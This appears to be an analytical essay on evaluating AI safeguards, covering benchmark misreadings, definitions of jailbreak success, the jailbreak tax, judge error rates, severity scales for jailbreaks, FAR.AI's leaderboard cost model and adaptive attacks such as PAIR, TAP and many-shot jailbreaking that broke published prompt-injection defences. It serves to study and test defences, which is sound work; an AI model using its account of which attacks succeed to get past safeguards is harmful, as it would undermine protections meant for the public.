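Anyone who uses a benchmark score to decide whether to buy or release a model, or to report on its safety, is treating the score as evidence about deployment, whatever the benchmark's designers intended. Conley and Chang write that benchmark results feed into purchasing decisions, safety reports and model cards (the documents in which developers describe their models), but they don't show how often buyers rely on the results. Maple and colleagues also list purchasing, along with release decisions and reports to regulators,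 among the purposes that benchmarks may have to serve.

A new model may score better on a safety benchmark without being safer, just because it is more capable. Conley and Chang cite an analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that many safety benchmarks, including tests of resistance to static attacks, correlate strongly with a model's general ability. Tests in which the attack adapts to the model correlated much less with ability, so they probably measure safety more closely.

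Nobody seems to have measured how often managers like the pharmacy's make either mistake, so the claim that people misread scores rests on what the scores are for. But a company that looks up a model's safety score probably expects it to apply to its own customers.

### Objections

Benchmark designers can reply that they claim only what they measure. This defence holds for MLCommons, which warns against treating a good result on plain requests as proof of resistance to jailbreaks, so readers who make that mistake are at fault. It is weaker for AdvBench and HarmBench, because researchers use them specifically to test how models behave towards adversaries. Even a careful benchmark invites misreading when it converts a rate into a grade such as "Very Good", because people tend to repeat the grade without the conditions attached to it.

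Another reply is that most users are not adversarial. For those users, a benchmark of harmful requests may well understate safety. The MLCommons rate of 11.08% for plain requests doesn't describe everyday use, such as a customer asking about opening hours, where the danger is far lower. If the pharmacy chain wants to know how often its assistant will embarrass it in an ordinary week, jailbreaks hardly matter.

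But the number of failures isn't the same as the amount of harm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is adversarial and succeeds half the time, while ordinary requests go wrong 0.1% of the time. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary failure, then the expected damage per 10,000 requests is

$$1 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 500 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 9{,}999 \times 0.001 \times 1 \approx 10$$

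for adversarial and ordinary use respectively. Adversarial users then cause about 98% of the damage with 0.01% of the requests. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed factor of 1,000. It could be far too low for a model that can help someone make a chemical weapon, and far too high for an assistant whose worst off-task output is a wedding speech. The objection is therefore strong for systems that can do little damage and weak for powerful general-purpose models.

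Developers can also point out that public benchmarks are only part of their testing. Anthropic, for example, paid people to spend thousands of hours attacking its classifiers, and the UK's AI Security Institute has looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's models. A developer with results like these knows much more about its model's weaknesses than it could learn from a benchmark score. Golchin and Wetter suspect that private tests rely on the same alarm words, because developers call their models reasonably safe and the rewritten requests still worked on all of those models. That inference is weak, because a developer may know about such failures and release the model anyway, having judged the harm tolerable or decided that other guards will catch it.

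Private testing is less useful to people outside the company. It tends to concentrate on the most serious dangers, such as biological and chemical weapons, and provides little information about altered prescriptions. Outsiders usually can't check it or use it to compare one company's model with another's. Even well-funded laboratories with large private datasets use public ones for comparison, according to Beyer and colleagues. They re-examined a 2024 paper by OpenAI researchers on teaching models to reason about safety rules, and found that key results would have been statistically inconclusive on the public datasets alone. The pharmacy's managers, who can't see the private data, couldn't have told whether the improvement was real.

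## When jailbreak tests overstate the danger

Jailbreak tests can also overstate the danger. A tester may count a response as a successful attack even though it is useless to the attacker because it is wrong, too vague to act on, or available from any search engine. A company that trusts such a result may refuse more of its honest customers' questions to stop attacks that did no harm.

### Four meanings of success

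When researchers report that a jailbreak succeeded, they may be making any of four claims:

1. The model did not refuse.
2. The answer is on the forbidden subject.
3. The answer is correct and usable.
4. The attacker could not have got it elsewhere.

A user might ask the pharmacy chain's assistant, in disguised form, how to alter a prescription. If the assistant replies with a rambling story about a pharmacist, only claim 1 is true. A few general remarks on prescription fraud would make claim 2 true as well. Claim 3 requires a method that would fool a real pharmacist, and claim 4 requires one that the user couldn't have found in an afternoon online.

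Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 80 get a reply other than a refusal, 60 get one on the subject, 30 get a usable answer and 3 get something the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere. As a chain of conditional probabilities, this is

$$0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.03$$

A tester could publish 80%, 60%, 30% or 3% as the attack success rate without miscounting anything.

Many testers check only the first or second claim. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, while still answering harmless ones. The index can help someone choose a model for a public chatbot, but a failure to refuse doesn't show that the answer was any good. The definition Wei and colleagues used covers only the first two claims.

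Claims 3 and 4 matter most when the danger is what the attacker learns. They matter less when the harm comes from what the system itself says or does. The car dealer's chatbot embarrassed its owner even though the offer it made was neither binding nor useful. If a jailbroken agent deletes a company's files, the damage is real even if the attacker knew another way to delete them.

### Loose scoring and unreliable judges

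Counting every reply that isn't a refusal as a success is easy, but it inflates the results. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark paper, found that loose scoring had made jailbreaks look more effective than they were. According to *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), StrongREJECT also applied jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions and found that the models' marks fell. Because the questions were harmless, the lower marks suggest that the jailbreaks themselves made the models less capable. AgentHarm, a 2024 test of agents, found little loss of ability, but it used only one jailbreak.

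The scoring method still matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by scoring the same attacks with a phrase search and with a model judge. A model judge is usually better, but it may lack the expertise to distinguish a working method from confident nonsense. People have the same difficulty, and even Golchin and Wetter's experts often disagreed about whether an answer was practical.

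A judge's false alarms distort low success rates the most. Let $t$ be the true share of harmful responses, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is

$$st + f(1-t)$$

For a judge with $s$ at 95% and $f$ at 5%, this gives:

| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 2% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
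| 0% | 5% |

This judge gives an accurate failure rate for a system that fails half the time, but reports a rate of nearly 6% for one that fails 1% of the time. It also hides most of the twofold difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%. As developers make models harder to jailbreak, a growing share of reported successes will be judging errors unless the judges improve too.

Testers who know $s$ and $f$ can correct for them, since $t = (\text{reported rate} - f)/(s - f)$. But they usually estimate both from a small set of human-labelled responses, and $f$ may be quite different for another attack. For example, the MLCommons judge's error rates on one labelled sample couldn't hold for the whole benchmark.

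A more specific rubric should help. For *FORTRESS* (2025), experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each with its own four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the response. A judge can then look for particular content without deciding alone what counts as dangerous. Scale AI's *Fortress* web page describes these questions, combined with a panel of model judges, as more reliable than general rubrics or keyword searches. The claim is plausible, though Scale AI is describing its own product. Reliability still depends on whether the experts wrote the right questions, and a panel helps little if all its members make the same mistakes.

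### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues tested the third claim without relying on a judge. Few people can assess a bomb design, and even an expert can't tell how good the answer would have been without the jailbreak. The team therefore took harmless questions with known answers, made models treat them as forbidden, and then jailbroke the models.

The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school mathematics problems and a set of competition problems at several levels of difficulty. They got models to refuse these in three ways, including a system prompt that banned the subject and extra training on refusals. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school problems with the system prompt and 95.5% with the extra training.

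The third method used a commercial model's own safety training. GPT-4o reworded the school problems so that a sum about apples became a sum about bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems. The strange wording alone might have made the problems harder, so the team also prepared versions about harmless things such as unicorns and magic potions. They kept a bomb problem only if the model could solve the harmless version.

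They call the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions the original model answers correctly. JailUtil is the share of correct answers among the jailbroken model's replies, leaving out refusals so that an attack that often fails to get past them doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. The unmodified Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school problems. An attack with a tax of 91% would reduce its accuracy to about 8%.

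#### What the attacks cost

The tax was that high for one attack, PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works. PAIR also reduced the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 80%. On the same problems, TAP, which extends PAIR, and a method that translates the question into another language each reduced accuracy by more than 40%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the attacks lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

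Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, largely preserved accuracy on both the biosecurity questions and the school problems. Two baselines, retraining the model to answer and adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt, did too. Since these baselines recovered nearly all of the model's ability, the refusal training can't have destroyed it.

Many-shot jailbreaking can still fail on particular questions. In one example, it got a model to answer a problem about two smugglers' pay. The model showed detailed working but got a difference of 7 kilograms. The correct answer was 20, which it had found without trouble when the cargo was harmless. A judge looking only for a detailed, cooperative reply would have counted the wrong answer as a successful jailbreak.

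An attacker model might also garble a question while rewriting it. Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's attacker model not to change the core of the question, and TAP still had one of the highest jailbreak taxes on the school problems, so garbling probably doesn't fully explain the tax. The tax wasn't lower for larger models or consistently higher for harder problems.

Nor did an attack's success rate predict its tax, which means that a ranking by success rate can mislead. Suppose one attack gets an answer 99% of the time with a tax of 91%, and another gets one only half the time with no tax. If the original model is right 93.9% of the time, the shares of attempts that produce a correct answer are

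$$0.99 \times 0.939 \times 0.09 \approx 8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.50 \times 0.939 \approx 47\%$$

The size of the tax also depends on the type of question. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The original Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.2% on the biosecurity questions, so a jailbreak that reduced it to guessing would have a tax of only 68%. On the mathematics problems, where guessing hardly ever works, the tax would be close to 100%.

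#### What the tax means for an attacker

Errors compound over a long project. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently, gets all ten right about 35% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces the per-step rate by 26%, to about 67%, the model gets all ten right less than 2% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can't spot a wrong answer. Someone writing software can run it, see that it fails and ask again, so a tax mostly slows them down. An amateur chemist may not discover a mistake until much later, or may be hurt by it. A high tax is therefore more reassuring for chemical weapons than for hacking.

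The models in this study date from 2024, and later results vary as widely. The two disguises that got past Anthropic's older classifiers had jailbreak taxes of about 34% and 56% on Claude Opus 4's answers to science questions, while FAR.AI's simple jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost none. Attackers can choose their method, so a high average tax gives little protection if even one working attack has a low tax.

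### Comparing success rates

Two accurate success rates may still not be comparable, because studies use different judges, requests and numbers of attempts.

Two public trackers from 2026 measure jailbreaks differently. FAR.AI counts the universal jailbreaks found in 1,500 attacks on each model. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. On its chemical weapons test, that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

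The average success rate of a set of attacks can't be converted into the number of universal jailbreaks, or the reverse. Suppose 100 attacks are each tried on 100 requests, with an average success rate of 5%. If 5 of the attacks work on every request and the other 95 work on none, the model has five universal jailbreaks. If each attack works on a different 5% of requests, the model has none, though a randomly chosen attempt still has a 5% chance of success.

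Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that developers had usually described their safeguards in their own terms, comparing a new model with the previous one. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models, so judging errors could create a gap between 0 and 448 only if they differed greatly between models.

### Anthropic's severity scale

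Success rates and jailbreak taxes don't measure whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) that makes this question central. The scale covers only computer security and has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

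Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
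- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill in using language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain also depends on whether the answers are usable. If a jailbreak yields many false leads and only an expert can pick out the good answers, the score goes down because the attacker still needs that expertise.

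Writing the four scores as $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$, the rule is roughly

$$\text{level} = 0 \ \text{ if } g = 0, \qquad \text{level} \ge \text{band}(g+b+w+d) \ \text{ if } g > 0$$

Here "band" means a table that converts the total into a level. Graders can raise that level at their discretion but not lower it. For example, they might raise it because of a single very dangerous output, even from a narrow or unreliable technique, or because of a weakness the developer can't fix soon.

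Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. In the example, no other tool could find the flaw that month. If a jailbreak had got a model to find it then, the capability gain would have been large, and the other three scores would have added to it. A grader could also have raised the level, because a hidden critical flaw in such widely used software is the kind of output that justifies doing so.

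Now suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today. The model has done the same thing as in the previous case, but every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so $g$ is zero, the other three scores no longer count, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

This is reasonable for Log4Shell, because the tools that lowered the score also help defenders. But the baseline can also change because another company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards. A jailbreak of a well-protected model would then score lower, even though attackers in general would be better equipped. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58, so jailbreaking a rival model would add little if it offered only what Grok can do. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the output is harmless or that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

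### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's, though nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scores before then. Kumari says the framework is meant to rank successful cyber jailbreaks so that organisations know which weaknesses to fix first.

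The press accounts of the Forum's framework point to several differences:

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level help with severe consequences | 3: about what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Lowest score for breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted |
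| Lowest score for discovery | Months of specialist work, or a technique kept confidential | Very high computing costs, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Final rating | One total, which graders can raise but not lower | Severity plus likelihood, with capability gain as a floor and a ceiling |

In the Forum's version, a jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain when it has almost no jailbreak tax, meaning that the jailbroken model performs about as well as an unguarded one. A zero again means that the attacker gains nothing over existing tools. Tom's Hardware gives the example of knocking a website offline by flooding it with traffic, a service that people can already buy on the black market.

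The ceiling may be the most useful change. If graders add up four scores, a jailbreak that offers a slight gain but anyone can look up and use may outrank one that offers a severe gain only to experts. Letting capability gain limit the other scores should prevent this. The Forum also stresses that a zero means companies should deal with the jailbreak under their usual policies and security ratings, not that it is harmless.

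### Objections to the severity scales

Security teams grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to the history of CVSS for lessons about the two new jailbreak scales. Many software flaws can be exploited reliably on a given version of a program, whereas a jailbreak may work on one attempt in twenty and stop working when the developer updates a classifier. Neither jailbreak scale has a separate score for how often the technique works.

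#### Developers grade their own failures

The developer usually has the best information about a jailbreak and the strongest interest in a low score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the findings are, decide for themselves when to fix them and don't promise to act. If weaker models could match what the Fable 5 jailbreak produced, as Anthropic says, the jailbreak gives no capability gain and scores zero on the company's own scale. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledges very limited knowledge of the details. It also describes Anthropic as trying to write rules for the whole industry.

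This doesn't make the scale wrong, and publishing it at least lets others challenge a score. But outsiders often can't check the score themselves. To find out whether a jailbreak restores a model's full ability, they need to compare the jailbroken model with an unguarded version, which for closed models usually only the developer has. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to these versions, which would also make it possible to measure the jailbreak tax on truly harmful tasks.

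#### Uplift is hard to measure

Capability gain, also called uplift, is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{attack succeeds} \mid \text{jailbroken model}) - P(\text{attack succeeds} \mid \text{other means})$$

The second probability is harder to estimate because it depends on everything else the attacker could have used. For some hacking tasks, testers can estimate both probabilities by having people attempt the tasks on a practice network, with and without the model, but they can't run the same experiment for building a nerve agent.

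Uplift also depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic gives its top score to help that is valuable to experts, but a beginner may be unable to use a method that experts know from the literature until a chatbot explains it. Suppose a jailbreak raises the chance of a successful attack from 0% to 1% for 10,000 beginners, and from 50% to 60% for 100 experts. The beginners would carry out 100 more successful attacks and the experts 10 more. The experts' attacks might be far worse, but a scale that gives beginners little weight would miss most of the additional attacks. This seems to be a real concern, given the person with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

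#### Attackers can combine narrow findings

Three narrow jailbreaks might together make a ten-step attack possible, even if none of them would be enough alone. A grader who scores each separately could reasonably rate all three low. One of Anthropic's reasons for raising a jailbreak's level is that it combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk. But the grader has to know about those findings, and some may concern another company's model, so there may be no single developer who can assess the combined risk.

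### How far this weakens the case against benchmarks

Benchmarks without adversarial users overstate safety only if systems fail more often under attack. If a response counts as a failure only when it gives the attacker correct and usable help, some of the measured increase in failures disappears.

The MLCommons result is more fragile. A jailbreak tax of 41% would be enough to cancel the whole rise in unsafe responses under attack if every harmful response depended on accurate information. But some harmful responses, such as sexual content, can break a company's rules without being accurate.

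Golchin and Wetter's result is much harder to dismiss. Their judge already counted only practical answers as successes, and 87.54% of the rewritten AdvBench requests succeeded. Even with a jailbreak tax as high as PAIR's 91%, about 7.9% of the rewritten requests would still produce a good answer. That is twice the 3.86% success rate for the original wording with no tax applied.

Excluding answers that are easy to find elsewhere should lower the rates for plain and disguised requests by the same proportion, because the availability of information doesn't depend on how an attacker phrases a request. If 90% of the answers were easy to find anyway, both rates would fall by 90%, and the rate for the rewritten requests would still be about 23 times the rate for the originals. A benchmark score would be just as poor a guide to behaviour under attack, but its errors would matter less.

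A jailbreak is less dangerous when the attacker could get the same help elsewhere, but how much less depends on the system. Nearly everything an attacker could extract from a pharmacy's assistant is already public, so the larger risks are probably embarrassment and bad advice to a customer. Outside availability reduces the danger least for the most capable models, because they can give help that no other tool provides.

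## How to test a system against users who adapt

The pharmacy chain's managers want to know how their assistant will cope with people who try to misuse it. A score on a fixed list of plain requests is too optimistic about such people, and a count of replies that merely weren't refusals may be too pessimistic. What the managers need is an estimate of a probability:

$$q(B) = P(\text{an attacker of a given kind succeeds within budget } B)$$

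### What a test has to specify

This probability is meaningful only if the testers define a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. A bored customer who wants free programming help and a dealer who wants to alter prescriptions will try different things, and the chain may care about only one of these attackers.

Testers should attack the whole deployed system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a jailbreak test whose simulated attackers adapt over a conversation, but OpenAI runs it without all the safeguards it uses in production and describes it as measuring one layer. A developer needs such a test to see what happens if the classifiers fail, but the pharmacy chain needs to test the finished product, with its system prompt, any topic filter and the tool for ordering repeat prescriptions. Each of these can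 stop an attack or make a new one possible.

The test must let attackers change their approach in response to the defence. Security researchers also usually assume that attackers know how the defence works, a convention that dates from nineteenth-century cryptography.

The testers' budget can be measured in hours, attempts or money. Finding no jailbreak after a year's work is much stronger evidence of safety than finding none after an hour's. Testers also have to define success before they start: whether an answer must be correct and usable, whether one answer is enough or the technique must work across a whole subject, and who judges whether an attempt succeeded.

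### Why feedback matters

A partial answer from a chatbot gives a user more to work with than a flat refusal. A combination lock shows how much feedback can help. A lock with three wheels of ten digits has 1,000 settings, and someone who learns only whether it has opened may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, they need at most 30 tries, because they can set one wheel at a time. A chatbot's replies are less informative than those clicks.

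A static test sends the same prompts regardless of how the system responds, so it can't measure the advantage users gain by adapting. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 known disguises. The static attack success rate is 1%, but a user who discovers the disguise that works will use it every time, and their success rate will be close to 100%.

Static tests also favour the defence because its designers have often seen the attacks and tuned it against them.

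### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers learned this over several years. By 2014 they knew that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and they went on to propose many defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how other researchers regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks. In 2017, two researchers got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures. Uesato and colleagues published their results in 2018.

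Training a classifier on a fixed collection of altered pictures helped little, since new alterations soon defeated it. Training worked better when an algorithm kept recomputing the alterations to defeat the classifier as it changed. Even then, the classifier became more robust only to the kind of alteration used in training.

Language models proved harder to attack automatically than image models. An algorithm that needed little computation could find a change to a picture that made an image model fail, and it did so more reliably than any person could. The equivalent algorithms for language models are slow and need a lot of computation, and skilled people often do better. Many researchers therefore went back to testing defences on fixed lists of old prompts, or ran a general-purpose automated attack with little computation. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image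 research a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences to find out how much the weak tests had missed. These defences add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter inputs and outputs, or rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

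Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, had a reported success rate of 2% on a static benchmark, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. For two defences that add instructions to the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. Adaptive attacks got past a filter called PIGuard less often, but still 71% of the time.

Attacks on MELON, a defence that uses a hidden check, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about its design and 95% when the attacker knew it fully. Keeping the design secret therefore stopped about a fifth of attacks, which is useful but well short of what a developer would want.

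The team also held a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A developer who runs only automated attacks will therefore miss some weaknesses. The human figure is for the whole group, so a typical participant may not have been able to beat every defence.

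Ten of the 12 defences were designed mainly against prompt injection and only two against jailbreaks. Attacks on those two succeeded 98% and 100% of the time, but two is a small sample. The team also did not test the full set of guards around a large commercial chatbot. They allowed themselves a great deal of computing power because they wanted to learn whether each defence could hold, not how much effort it took to break. A defence that makes an attack take a hundred times more effort and one that does nothing could both have attack success rates above 90%.

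The paper is therefore strong evidence against trusting static tests. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so loose automatic scoring is unlikely to explain the results. The paper is much weaker evidence that defences are useless, and they think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

One measure of how hard a system is to break is the cost of breaking it, which was central to FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard. Its researchers built attacks from 67 known components. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. They sent the attacks through the companies' paid interfaces, where each company could run guards around its model.

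The attacks carried 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that stated no purpose, and half were plainly malicious. Running every attack with every request on four models would have taken 2.16 million conversations, so Timm and colleagues used three stages:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if at least four succeeded.
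2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests and again required at least half to succeed.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%.

The early stages discard few good attacks. One that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
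|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks far more often than the random ones, at 77% versus 6.3% for Grok 4.5 and 46% versus 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, so someone who did might do better still. Both kinds of search tended to succeed most on the same pairs of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs. Random search therefore seems a reasonable way to find a system's weak areas, though it understates how weak they are.

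Jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 that were universal in at least one domain cost $58 each on average. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, claims that this was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The expert had found ten in that domain for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

#### How reliable the counts are

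A language model scored each response on whether it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content listed in a rubric. A response counted as a success only if all three scores were high enough. People on FAR.AI's team then labelled 600 responses and agreed with the judge on 89% of them. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

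The counts are therefore probably too low. If the judge missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the final stage. Missed successes don't seem to explain the zeros, though, because the labellers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two companies with no failures.

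The judge didn't assess whether the answers were correct or gave an attacker anything new. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which the jailbreak tax disappeared as models became more capable. That is some reason to take the successes seriously, but it doesn't show that these answers were correct.

#### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are what the researchers spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Total spending works out to about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

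An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, tests the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that passes. A sample of 103 is large enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

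$$\text{cost} = c \times \big[\,8 + s\,(103 - 8)\,\big] \times \frac{N}{W} \times d$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt and $s$ is the share of combinations that pass the quick trial, so the term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. $N$ is the number of combinations tested and $W$ is the number expected to pass both steps, so an attacker would have to work through $N/W$ combinations. The last factor, $d$, is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-duplicates.

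Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the quick trial, 20 out of 1,000 would pass both steps, and $d$ is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination and works through 50 combinations, at a cost of

$$0.05 \times 17.5 \times 50 \times 1.5 \approx \$66$$

Under this cost model, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain (excluding biology). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. These estimates are higher than the simple averages. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 for Grok 4.5's cyber domain, where the modelled cost is $206. An attacker who skips the quick trial would pay $954 in the same domain.

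When the researchers varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than any single price. The prices also leave out the attacker's time and the work of building FAR.AI's software, so they don't show what an attacker starting from scratch would spend.

#### A lower bound when the search finds nothing

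For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, $W$ is practically zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. But finding nothing in 1,000 tries doesn't mean there is nothing to find. If a share $p$ of all combinations worked, the chance that $n$ random ones would all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

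Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n = 1{,}000$, at most about 0.3% of combinations work, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. Timm and colleagues apply the rule by replacing $W$ with 3, which gives a lower bound of about $14,200.

This is a bound on the average cost. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would still have about a 26% chance of finding a working one in the first 100 tries, for less than a third of that cost. The bound is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show which of those defences is strongest.

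#### What a pass leaves open

The bound applies only to someone who draws static attacks from FAR.AI's collection, and the announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each needs its own search against the live system, which would have been too expensive across so many attacks and requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems, where static ones stop making progress.

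A test against known static attacks is more informative when the system fails than when it passes. A system that fails would also fail against an adaptive attacker, who can use the same attacks, while a pass shows only that the attacker will need different ones.

For example, the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports on its blog that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that the institute reported, and FAR.AI tested the model only after release, so the results don't strictly conflict. But the institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar methods, so FAR.AI's zero shouldn't be read as evidence that none remained.

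### Expert time

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares biological misuse tests of two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The earlier system took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

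This is real progress, and the institute attributes such gains to added layers of safeguards and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. But the comparison involves only two systems, and luck can affect the result of a single search. Seven hours is also not long for a determined attacker with the right skills. By the time of the report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards.

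Progress was also uneven. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and the institute often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model on other subjects. Basic, widely available techniques worked on some recent systems. The institute also compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted human attackers in a public competition. Differences in test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A company's work on its defences seems to matter much more than its model's capability.

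In April 2026, the institute needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5. That test concerned computer security rather than biology, so the result doesn't mean that defences had got worse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute could not verify OpenAI's final fix.

### Principles for evaluating safeguards

A test result needs to fit into a larger argument about whether a system is safe enough to release. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

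1. State what the safeguards must prevent, against which attackers, and on what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, from red teaming, static tests and automated attacks, and involve third parties.
4. Plan to repeat the assessment, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

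Stating the requirement before collecting evidence makes it harder to change the requirement to fit the results. A developer who tests first can always describe the system as protected against whichever attacks failed. The institute also wants developers to show their reasoning to outsiders, who can look for gaps, and to publish it, with redactions if necessary.

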